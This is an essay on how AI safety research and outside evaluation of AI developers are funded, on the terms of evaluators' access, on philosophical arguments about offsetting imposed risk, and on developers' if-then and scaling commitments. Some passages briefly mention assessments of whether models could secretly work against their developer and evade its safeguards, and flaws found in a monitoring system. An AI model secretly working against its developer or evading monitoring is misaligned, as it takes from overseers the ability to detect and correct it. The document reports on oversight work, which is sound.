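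The next wave of donations may be far larger. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger said that if donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give roughly $40 billion a year, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Most of it would probably go to causes unrelated to AI, but even 0.5% would be $200 million, more than Coefficient's whole commitment to Resolution. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November.

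Stan (2026) concluded in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how highly investors value those companies. Suppose a donor holds $10 billion in Anthropic shares and gives away 10% of their value every year. If an outside evaluator publishes a damaging report and the share price falls by 20%, her annual giving drops from $1 billion to $800 million. The evaluator receives only a small fraction of her giving, so the direct loss gives him little reason to keep quiet. He is more likely to worry that she will take the report personally.

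A listing also makes this problem easier to fix, because shareholders can sell. Employees of a newly listed company usually have to wait some months to sell, but then a donor can sell her Anthropic shares and buy a fund that tracks the whole market. She no longer gains much from the company's growth, though she may still have friends there.

Coefficient still relies mainly on one couple, its founders Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, that over $200 million of that came from other donors. Most of the couple's fortune comes from Facebook. Moskovitz has reportedly moved much of his early stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle. If so, he can't profit from it personally, but the amount available for grants would still rise and fall with Anthropic's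 value.

Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less personal stake than others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. That may well be true today, but Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of two main channels for the new money, so Anthropic's employees could soon provide a much larger share of its budget.

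METR tries to stay independent of AI developers. According to its *Why donate?* page, it can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This rules out a cheque from an Anthropic engineer, but it is less clear whether it also rules out a grant from a foundation that pools the engineer's money with other people's and chooses the recipients itself.

### The outside assessments of autumn 2026

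Dario Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October, and OpenAI announced its own on 16 November.

| Assessor | Developer | Subject | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto for Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions |
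| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unknown |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Two public reports, from which OpenAI can ask to redact confidential material |
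| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What goes on inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it free use of their models, as it explains in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, sometimes asks companies to cover its costs. It discloses whether it took money and never lets payment depend on the results. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each of OpenAI's assessors will do but doesn't mention whether OpenAI pays them.

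Anthropic's terms give METR a lot of freedom. Six METR staff have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legal advice or the design of the models. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers published to protect their trade secrets, so Anthropic seems to have accepted less control than it wanted.

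Anthropic also requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Operational independence is hard to achieve because even an evaluator that takes no money relies on the developer for access to unreleased models.

OpenAI's terms are tighter and vary by assessor. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that nobody would be able to read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other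 employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. Mother Jones disclosed that it has a conflict of interest too, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. But its account of Apollo's terms largely matches Apollo's own announcement.

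Zvi quotes those terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety check. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI also can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, which is a real protection, though an engineer may still not want to be the source. Zvi reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in METR's report on Hugging Face, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with outside collaborators. Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, their former colleagues may now say less to assessors.

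Goodfire's position is the most awkward. The company sells interpretability tools, and Zvi thought its work for OpenAI looked much like a contractor's. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. Goodfire's researchers may do excellent work, and the company was never meant to serve mainly as a public watchdog, but its presence should not count as independent oversight.

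METR had already published several results by then. METR's *Updates* page lists reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November. METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring system appeared on 22 October. OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators had agreed to this and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. If Apollo began its four months of work in mid-November, it will finish in mid-March 2027.

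METR refuses payment but still has conflicts of interest. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that this had affected its decisions. It allowed companies to drop out of the exercise silently, disputed only the redactions it thought especially important, and in some cases held back an unflattering claim. Few organisations admit such influence, and the admission is a reason to trust METR more, but it also shows that access can influence an evaluator that takes no money.

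### Which safeguards help

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, and it would have prevented most of the trouble over FrontierMath. Some groups already disclose small gifts. MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, reports on its *Financial Transparency* page that OpenAI gave it product access worth an estimated $120,000 in March 2026.

But readers don't always know how to adjust for a disclosed conflict of interest. In an experiment published in 2005 by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people guess the value of the coins in a jar, and some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to reveal the incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

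A pooled fund with its own selection panel, such as The Alignment Project, deals well with industrial selection because the developer doesn't choose the grantees. But the developer still chooses which funds to join, so OpenAI can support a fund for alignment and ignore one for research on restraint. A fund is also safer with many backers. If one of five equal funders leaves, the fund loses 20% of its income, whereas a group with a single funder would lose everything. Paying several years of funding in advance would also help, since grantees would have less reason to worry about renewal.

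The right to publish matters most for people who test models. Anthropic's terms for METR are much better than the ones METR accepted from OpenAI in June, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgment, as they did when Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October study. Stronger terms would let a second outside group see the unredacted evidence and say whether it supports the published conclusions.

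Some groups can afford to refuse developers' money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can easily do without an evaluation fee. A small university group that turned down £450,000 from a fund with OpenAI's money in it might not do the project at all, which would make nobody safer. It also seems odd to ask charities to pay for safety testing for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which is a reasonable argument for SecureBio's practice of sometimes charging developers for its costs.

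Public money avoids both problems in principle, especially if it comes from general taxation or a compulsory levy that developers can't withdraw. But Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and the departure of much of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to Resolution fits that pattern. Governments also have interests of their own. British ministers want AI companies to invest in Britain and want hospitals to adopt the companies' products, so a government institute may sometimes find it hard to publish bad news.

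Critics who want researchers to refuse developers' money should also consider that replacing it would leave independent funders with less for other work. If Coefficient replaced OpenAI's £5.6 million to give a dozen theorists independent income, it would have £5.6 million less for work that OpenAI has strong reasons to avoid, such as investigating OpenAI or designing the rules for a halt. It would probably be better to let developers pay for proofs that anyone can check, and to reserve independent money for the people who have to decide whether a developer's model is safe.

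## Whether reducing a risk can make up for imposing one

P5 is the claim that a developer whose grants lower the risk on balance may impose the risk that remains, even on people who never agreed to it. Philosophers have debated this kind of reasoning mostly in connection with carbon emissions.

A passenger who flies to Thailand adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, and can then pay for trees that will absorb at least as much. This is *offsetting*, which means making up for a harm or risk one causes by preventing an equal or larger one. Baras (2022), in *Carbon Offsetting*, points out that an average American emits more than 14 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year and could offset all of it for about $210. If emitting and offsetting were morally the same as never emitting, Americans could pay $210 a year and fly without guilt. Baras thinks people should offset what they emit, but argues that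 it is better not to emit.

### Cancelling a risk before anyone is exposed

In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Barry and Cullity (2021) asked when a risky action becomes permissible because the same person also acts to reduce the risk. Berkey (2024), in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, retells their main example. A man's boat trip releases 100 units of a toxin into a river, enough on average to cause one death from cancer in the town downstream. While boating, he also runs a machine that removes 100 units of the toxin.

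Barry and Cullity think he may do this. They restated their reasons in a later paper, *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. How much risk an action imposes depends on people's prospects, meaning the possible outcomes, the harm in each and the probability of each.
2. Actions that worsen nobody's prospect impose no risk.
3. Taking out as much toxin as one puts in, at the right time, leaves everyone's prospect as it was.
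4. So boating and extracting together impose no risk.

They illustrate the second step with a lottery that decides who will suffer some harm. Shaking the bag just before the draw will probably change who loses, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to lose. The relevant probabilities are those a reasonable person would assign on the available evidence.

They don't give credit for every good deed that happens to lower a risk:

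| What the man does besides boating | Does it cancel the risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 100 units out of the same river | Yes | The town's prospect is unchanged |
| Takes out 100 units that the town had already paid him to remove | No | He owed the town that anyway |
| Pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a trip that would have released 100 units | No | He has only replaced Ned's pollution with his own |
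| Takes 100 units out of a different river | No | He has helped other people and left the town worse off |

On this view, a person can cancel the risk from a flight by planting trees, but not by giving other people cleaner stoves so that they emit less. Barry and Cullity add that the flight may still be objectionable in other ways even if its risk is cancelled.

The philosopher Orri Stefánsson objected that someone who emits and offsets is like the man who cleans a different river, because the emissions harm some people and the trees save others. Barry and Cullity answered that nobody can tell in advance who these people are, so nobody's prospect is worse. Pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing also changes who will have an accident later. They concede that trees usually absorb the carbon some time after the plane has emitted it, but think the delay matters little. The philosopher John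 Broome had estimated that one person's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by about six months in total, spread over more than 1,000 years. If offsets lag by one year, the loss falls to about four hours.

Elson's *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms* (2024) also defends offsets, arguing that shifting harm from some people to others need not be unjust. A reply, *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* (2024), argues that delay can raise the risk and that refraining from emitting is a defensible default in any case.

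### Making up for harm by helping other people

In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson agree with Stefánsson. Weather is so chaotic that moving a few kilograms of gas eventually changes where storms strike. Flying and then planting a forest to offset the emissions therefore kills some people who would have lived, even as it saves others. The paper compares the passenger to an arsonist who burns down a house with a family of six inside, then prevents at least as many deaths by paying for fire safety in poor countries.

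They also give a counterexample to the argument about prospects. A mercenary fires into the air so that her bullets will fall on a crowd, then regrets it and throws the crowd her bulletproof vest. Nobody knows who will pick it up, so it lowers each person's risk by as much as the bullets raised it. She still clearly acted wrongly. But much of the reaction to her case may come from the fact that she was trying to kill people, which neither an airline passenger nor an AI developer is trying to do.

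John and colleagues' most general argument is that offsetting harm by helping strangers can't be limited to small wrongs. If a gift to strangers can make up for a minor harm, a somewhat larger gift should make up for a slightly worse one. Repeating this step often enough leads to the conclusion that a large enough gift would make up for murder. To avoid that result, a defender of offsetting has to draw a sharp line between two almost identical wrongs or give up some other plausible principle. John and colleagues conclude that helping strangers never makes a wrong permissible, although people who have already emitted greenhouse gases should still pay for offsets.

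Someone could accept a sharp line between permitted and forbidden risks, since laws draw many such lines. But this would do little to help a developer, because a serious risk of killing everyone would probably be forbidden.

Foerster, in *Moral Offsetting*, considers cases in which the harm remains even after the good deed. Jeff thinks eating meat harms animals, so he eats it but gives an extra $200 a year to animal charities. Foerster says the donation offsets the wrongness of eating meat if eating meat alone is wrong but doing both is permissible. He adds that Jeff must be donating for the sake of offsetting, and that it must be possible to donate without eating meat. Whether this kind of offsetting can work depends on the moral theory:

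| Moral theory | Can the donation make eating meat permissible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do the best set of actions open to you | No | Jeff could donate and give up meat |
| Do whatever would turn out best, given what you would really do next | Yes | If Jeff gave up meat, he would donate less |
| Do enough good over your whole life | Yes | The donation counts towards the total |
| Do enough good with each action | No | The donation is a separate action |
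| Follow the rules that would do most good if people obeyed them | Probably not | Better rules would require Jeff to do both |
| Follow the rules that would do most good if people accepted them | Possibly | People may be likelier to keep to easier rules |
| Never treat anyone merely as a means (Kant) | Probably not | Helping one victim doesn't change how Jeff treats another |

Foerster is more hopeful about blame. He thinks a good deed can make up for the blame someone deserves, even if the original action stays wrong. This requires the person to care at least partly about those he helps, not only about his own record. On this view, a developer that funds research because it worries about people's safety deserves more credit than one that wants good publicity, but the credit doesn't make its next training run permissible.

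He also recommends "moral triaging", in which people who know they won't fulfil all their duties start with those that do the most good for the least effort. A developer that is going to keep building can fund alignment research for this reason, without pretending that the research excuses the building.

### What an alignment grant resembles

An alignment grant comes closest to cancelling a risk when the funder builds the resulting method into its own model before anyone uses it. John and colleagues accept that a factory owner who fits a filter to her own chimney prevents the harm. But a company that trains dangerous models already owes people reasonable precautions. Research that only meets this duty is like the extraction the town had already paid for, so the developer can claim credit only for research that goes beyond the duty.

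Rivals may also use the method, which would benefit everyone. But Barry and Cullity give no credit for preventing a risk that someone else would have imposed, as in the example of Ned. A developer that defends itself by saying its rivals would build the same systems resembles the boater who points to Ned's plans.

Berkey thinks this rule is too strict. Suppose extracting 100 units costs $100 and Ned will stay at home for $50. The boater could spend $50 on Ned and $50 on extracting 50 units, which leaves the river cleaner than spending the whole $100 on extraction. Under Barry and Cullity's view, the boater may not do this but may choose the dirtier option. Berkey instead proposes that people who impose a risk must spend at least what it would cost to remove their own contribution completely, so that nobody pays less because other people are behaving badly. They must then use the money in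 whatever way lowers the total risk most.

Berkey's rule is more sensible, since it lets a developer take credit for helping its rivals. But it is also demanding. If no extractor exists, paying Ned can't make it permissible for the boater to impose the risk. No one yet knows how to remove the risk from a very capable AI system at any price, so under Berkey's rule a developer can't make building one permissible by funding research that mainly helps its rivals.

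Byrne's *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die* adds two more conditions. In one example, a gunman is about to play Russian roulette with Ben, using an eight-chamber revolver with four bullets. Annie swaps the revolver for one with six chambers and steals one bullet, so Ben's chance of dying is still one half. Byrne thinks she hasn't wronged Ben.

In another example, two gunmen each plan to fire once at Ben, again with four bullets in eight chambers, so his overall chance of dying is 75%. Annie steals two bullets from the first gunman, which lowers it to 62.5%. He fires and misses. She then gives the second gunman a six-chamber revolver for his four bullets, which undoes the reduction. Here Byrne thinks she does wrong Ben, because the danger she reduced had already passed when she created a new one. Likewise, an alignment method that arrives in 2029 can't cancel a risk that people faced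 in 2026, though it may lower the risk from later models.

Byrne also thinks offsetting works only for someone who raises the chance of a death without raising the chance that she herself kills the victim. If Annie fires a bullet into the air and it kills Ben, she has wronged him even if she stopped someone else from doing the same. A developer that mainly speeds up the race is like Annie swapping revolvers, whereas one whose own model causes a catastrophe is more like Annie firing the gun. Byrne admits that cases in between are hard to classify, and a misaligned model that acts against its developer's wishes is probably one of them.

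Alignment grants have one advantage over carbon offsets. A catastrophe that killed everyone would have the same victims whoever caused it, so a developer that lowers the chance of one at least protects the people it puts at risk. Grants for the arts or local journalism, which the OpenAI Foundation also makes, don't lower that risk. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) argues that people who put others at risk have a stronger reason to reduce those particular risks than to support a charity that does more good. If that is right, a developer should put alignment ahead of most other good causes.

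Most outside grants are more like donations to a general fund for cleaner rivers than like an extractor that removes a boat's own pollution as it travels. They may produce nothing, any results usually come too late for the models in use when the research began, and much of the benefit is in making other companies' systems safer. Such grants are well worth making, but they are not the same as removing the risk a company itself creates.

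### How much research it takes to break even

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% without a particular developer and 11% with it. Outside research then has to cut the total risk by one eleventh, or about 9.1%, to bring it back to 10%. In general, if the risk is *b* without the developer and the developer adds *a*, the research has to cut the total by:

*a*/(*b* + *a*)

A 1% cut would be an impressive result for a dozen grants, but it would lower the risk by only 0.11 percentage points, to 10.89%. If each new programme cut the remaining risk by 1%, the developer would need ten of them to offset the risk it had added.

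The reduction needed depends heavily on how much risk the developer adds. If rivals would replace nearly all of its work, so that it adds only 0.2 points, research has to cut the total risk by about 2%. If it leads the field and adds 5 points, research has to cut the total by a third. The race argument therefore matters even to people who think offsetting can work in principle.

A developer also has to decide whether it may count reductions in the risk from other companies' systems. Suppose those systems pose 10 points of risk, the developer's own systems add one, and research cuts every risk by one eleventh. The research removes one point in total, about 0.91 from other companies' systems and 0.09 from the developer's. If total risk is what counts, the developer has offset the risk it added. Barry and Cullity would say that it still imposes about 0.91 of its original point, because it gets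 no credit for preventing danger that others would have caused.

The same research would also reduce the risk if the developer stopped. Stopping and still funding it would cut the risk from 10% to about 9.1%. If the developer continues, funding that only offsets the added risk leaves the total at 10%, the same as stopping and giving nothing.

### Why the average can mislead

Nobody knows how hard alignment is, and development and research may have very different effects depending on the answer, even if they balance on average. In this illustration, the averages match the example above:

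| Difficulty of alignment | Chance that this is the true case | Risk without the developer | Risk with the developer | Risk with the developer and its grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 1% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Middling | 30% | 5% | 6% | 3% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Average | | 10% | 11% | 10% |

The grants cut the average risk by one point, exactly as much as the developer added. But almost all of that reduction comes in the middling case, where the grants halve the risk. If alignment is hard, the developer adds 3.5 points to everyone's risk and the grants remove none.

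The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Researchers make the fastest progress on failures they know how to test for, and those failures are more likely to be the important ones if alignment is fairly manageable. More capable systems, however, add the most danger when nobody knows how to control them.

Barry and Cullity's argument gives the developer a good reply. Nobody knows which case is real, so on present evidence everyone faces a 10% risk either way, and nobody's prospects are worse. People often accept this reasoning in medicine. A vaccine that prevents many deaths may cause a few, and a patient can sensibly take it without knowing whether it will save her or kill her.

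However, the developer breaks even only if the estimated odds are right. If the chance of the hard case is 30% and that of the middling case 20%, the average risk is 13.5% without the developer and 14.05% with the developer and its grants. An error of ten percentage points in these odds is therefore enough to turn breaking even into an increase of 0.55 points. The developer also fails to break even if it learns that alignment is hard and carries on anyway, since it would then knowingly add 3.5 points of risk with no reduction to offset them.

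The table may understate the value of research in the hard case. Even if researchers can't solve the problem, they may be able to prove that it's too hard to solve in time. If that warning persuaded the developer to stop, the risk in the hard case would fall from 43.5% to 40%, and the average to 9.3%. Research would then be most useful in the hard case.

### Consequences, consent and fairness

People who judge actions only by their consequences should welcome a real reduction in risk, but most of them will also want the developer to choose the best option available. As John and colleagues point out, a person can usually donate without doing the harm, and a developer can usually fund research without training a larger model. They allow for an exception when someone can get the money only by doing the harm, though they would call this choosing the lesser evil rather than offsetting. People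 who make the revenue argument claim that AI companies are in this position.

Foerster's second theory, on which people should do whatever would turn out best given how they would actually behave, is more favorable to developers. If a company would cancel its grants as soon as it stopped building, then its choice is between continuing with grants and stopping without them, and slightly better research would make continuing the safer option. This seems too convenient, because the company can use its own unwillingness to fund research after stopping as an excuse to continue.

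People who think in terms of rights mainly ask whether those exposed to a risk have agreed to it. *Imposed Risk Controversies*, a 1982 article, argues that treating people as having accepted a risk merely because they already live near its source assumes a choice they never made. A customer who signs up for a chatbot may accept some risk to her own work, but she can't accept a risk of extinction on behalf of her neighbours.

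Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, since it would also prevent people from driving. Barry and Cullity estimate that 50 years of driving by an average American takes a total of about 80 hours of life from pedestrians under 20, and most people accept that. One percentage point of extinction risk is much larger. If the average person has 40 years left to live, it takes about five months of expected life from each person on Earth. Laws can sometimes stand in for individual consent, as they do for aviation, but most of the people exposed to American and Chinese AI systems can't vote in either country.

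Fairness depends on who gains and who bears the risk. Courts in the United States often decide whether someone was negligent by comparing the cost of a precaution with the total harm it would be expected to prevent. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* recommends starting instead with the individuals who have most at stake on each side. An investor might lose a fortune if a developer slowed down, but a farmer in Malawi who may never use the developer's products might lose his life if it didn't. It would be hard to justify the risk to him by pointing to the size of the investor's gains.

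Philosophers disagree about whether an offset must benefit the same people who were put at risk. In *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, Berkey argues that when those people are already unjustly well off, it can be better to spend the money on people in greater need. This may sometimes be right when the people at risk live in a wealthy neighbourhood, but the argument doesn't help a developer whose models endanger everyone, including the poorest.

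American law has also restricted such exchanges. A 1984 Cato Institute article gives the example of a nuclear plant that wants to release more radiation and offset this by paying local dentists to replace their old X-ray machines. The law didn't allow it, even if total radiation would have stayed the same. The ban may have prevented some useful bargains, but it protected people who lived near the plant and never went to those dentists.

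### The victims of delay

The examples so far have left out the people who would die waiting for cures that AI might bring. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that very capable AI would prevent all of these deaths, and that one developer's exit would delay it by six months. About 30 million more people would die because of the delay. Counting only people alive today, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million deaths on average.

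On these numbers, the developer should stop if it can't offset the extra risk. If its grants do offset it, continuing is better than stopping without funding research, because the risk is the same and the cures come sooner. But stopping and funding research would be better than either. It would lower the risk by a further 0.91 percentage points, which is worth about 73 million lives, while the delay in cures would lose 30 million.

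Assuming that AI would prevent all deaths is very generous. If it prevented a tenth of them, a six-month delay would lead to 3 million deaths. If the developer added only 0.2 percentage points of risk because rivals would replace it, that risk would still amount to 16 million expected deaths, and its exit would probably delay AI by much less than six months. The deaths caused by delay are a serious reason to continue, but they are a stronger reason for a developer whose systems are nearly safe than for one whose systems are not.

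A defender of rights may answer that letting a sick person die is not as bad as killing a healthy one. A patient with a fatal illness can volunteer for a dangerous drug trial, but she can't enrol her neighbours without their consent. Fairness also matters, because people have very different reasons to want AI soon, and a gamble that makes sense for an 85-year-old may be terrible for a ten-year-old. In a rich country, the 85-year-old's chance of dying within the year is very roughly one in ten, while the ten-year-old's is closer to one in ten thousand.

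### Who has to prove that the risk falls

People already argue about how to prove that a carbon offset worked. Spiekermann, in *Causal and Moral Additionality in Carbon Offsetting*, holds that an offset is meaningful only if the project makes the difference to emissions. An inspector can count trees and estimate how much carbon they hold, but nobody can measure a percentage point of catastrophe risk. A developer that claims to have offset the risk it imposes is therefore relying on someone's judgment, usually its own.

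Small errors can reverse the result. Suppose a developer estimates that its grants cut the total risk by 10%, slightly more than the 9.1% it needs. If it has overestimated the effect by a fifth, the true cut is 8.3% and the total risk has gone up. If it has underestimated the risk from its own models, and they add 1.5 points instead of 1, it needs a cut of 13%. A company that wants to continue has an incentive to make both mistakes, even if its staff are honest.

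The problem grows with the number of developers. If five companies each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly deciding that they have reduced as much risk as they have imposed, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 67%. The most optimistic company is the most likely to go ahead, and everyone is exposed to the result.

There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer. It creates the danger, knows most about its own systems, and gains if people believe its estimate. People would expect the same of a neighbour who wanted to store explosives in his garage. He would have to show, not just claim, that the smoke alarms he had paid for elsewhere in the street were enough to make up for the danger.

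Critics of a slowdown can fairly reply that nobody can prove a net reduction in risk to within a tenth of a point, so a strict burden of proof would amount to a ban, which would also harm people. They can also ask advocates of stopping to show that stopping would reduce the risk. But uncertainty weakens the developer's case more when its defence is that it has made up for a risk. Someone who says she has repaid a debt should be able to say roughly how much she owed and how much she paid. No developer has published an estimate of either the catastrophic risk it has added or the amount it has removed.

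## Making continued development depend on research results

A developer that can't show how much risk its research has removed could commit in advance to holding back its next model until researchers reach a named result. At present, if a grant fails, the developer loses only the money. Under this commitment it would also lose time, so it would have a strong reason to fund work that succeeds. The value of the commitment depends on what triggers it, who judges the result, and what the developer must do if the result is bad.

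### Promised shares of spending

The simplest promises are about inputs, such as computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, for use over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. That month Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. OpenAI had also never made clear how to calculate the share.

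Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team would have received less than "20%" suggests. Friar puts OpenAI's computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of what the company had two years later. The promised amount may have been higher, because "secured" could include capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

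Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors asked for more in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Science, May 2024), calling on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Without published safety budgets, outsiders can't tell which developers, if any, come close to that share.

A company can commit a fixed share of its spending to safety immediately, an accountant can check it, and the safety budget grows along with the capabilities budget. If the share is a third, every extra $2 billion for capabilities requires another $1 billion for safety. But a company could reach a third by reclassifying work it would have done anyway, such as the training that makes a chatbot pleasant to use. Even honest spending may not produce results. If two companies each spend $3 billion out of $9 billion on safety, and only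 one learns how to detect hidden aims in a model, a spending rule lets both start their next model on the same day.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment depends on a model's capabilities rather than a company's spending. In the general form given in Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a developer commits to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying deployment or development if they aren't ready. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve company policies of this kind.

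Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "tripwire" is a model's ability to advise a malicious non-expert well enough to give him a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer whose model can do this may release it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice. It must also keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them. If it can't do both, it shouldn't deploy or even store the model. In practice it would probably have to pause development when it saw warning signs.

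Part of the appeal is that people can agree on the commitment while disagreeing about the danger. Someone who expects the capability next year will expect safeguards next year, while someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect the company to lose only the cost of the tests. But testing for the capability is hard, and Karnofsky describes several compromises:

| Test | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Ask novices to make the real weapon, with and without the model | Far too dangerous to run |
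| Give them a similar laboratory task with a harmless substitute | Slow and expensive |
| Give them a human expert to consult by chat | Shows where advice helps, but doesn't test any model |
| Ask the model questions about biology and chemistry | Cheap, but much easier than the real task |

Developers mostly use the last kind. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but passing one does not show that a model is dangerous. Results can also understate a model's ability, because it may do much better with different prompts or extra tools, or overstate it, because the model may have memorised similar questions.

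Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer that makes the safeguards compulsory when a model gets near the tripwire. The buffer has to be large if capability grows quickly. If capability doubles every four months and a company tests every three, capability grows about 1.7-fold (2^0.75) between tests. The company would have to act when a model reached about 60% of the dangerous level, assuming it could measure that level at all.

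OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" capability threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be at that level in cybersecurity. By then, the company was holding back its largest planned training run. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, and two days later it began releasing the model with restrictions on its most powerful cyber abilities.

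This is roughly how an if-then commitment is supposed to work, with a dangerous capability leading to delay and then to safeguards. But OpenAI itself chose the threshold, ran the tests and decided that the safeguards were good enough. Its leaders can also reject its internal Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, although a board committee oversees their decisions.

Karnofsky didn't expect voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long. He wanted outside auditors, and eventually regulation stricter than the rules companies would set for themselves. He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

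### Anthropic's weaker pledge

Anthropic made the best-known commitment of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels" and listed the safeguards each level would require. If Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

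Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unilateral pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), which summarizes an interview in Time, reports that Anthropic instead promised to publish safety roadmaps and to issue risk reports every three to six months. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for outside reviewers and includes a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry.

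Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition. Anthropic (2026) added that governments had moved slowly and that the tests had become hard to interpret. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing them didn't prove the risk was high, and a longer laboratory study was also inconclusive.

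The argument about competition repeats the race argument and has the same weakness. A pledge to pause restricts a company only when it lacks the safeguards it needs, which is when the public most needs the pledge. If pressure from rivals is a good enough reason to drop the pledge at that point, the pledge never offered much protection. Anthropic was at least open about changing its mind.

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He acknowledged that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. Anyone who joined the company or publicly defended it partly because of the pledge had some reason to feel misled.

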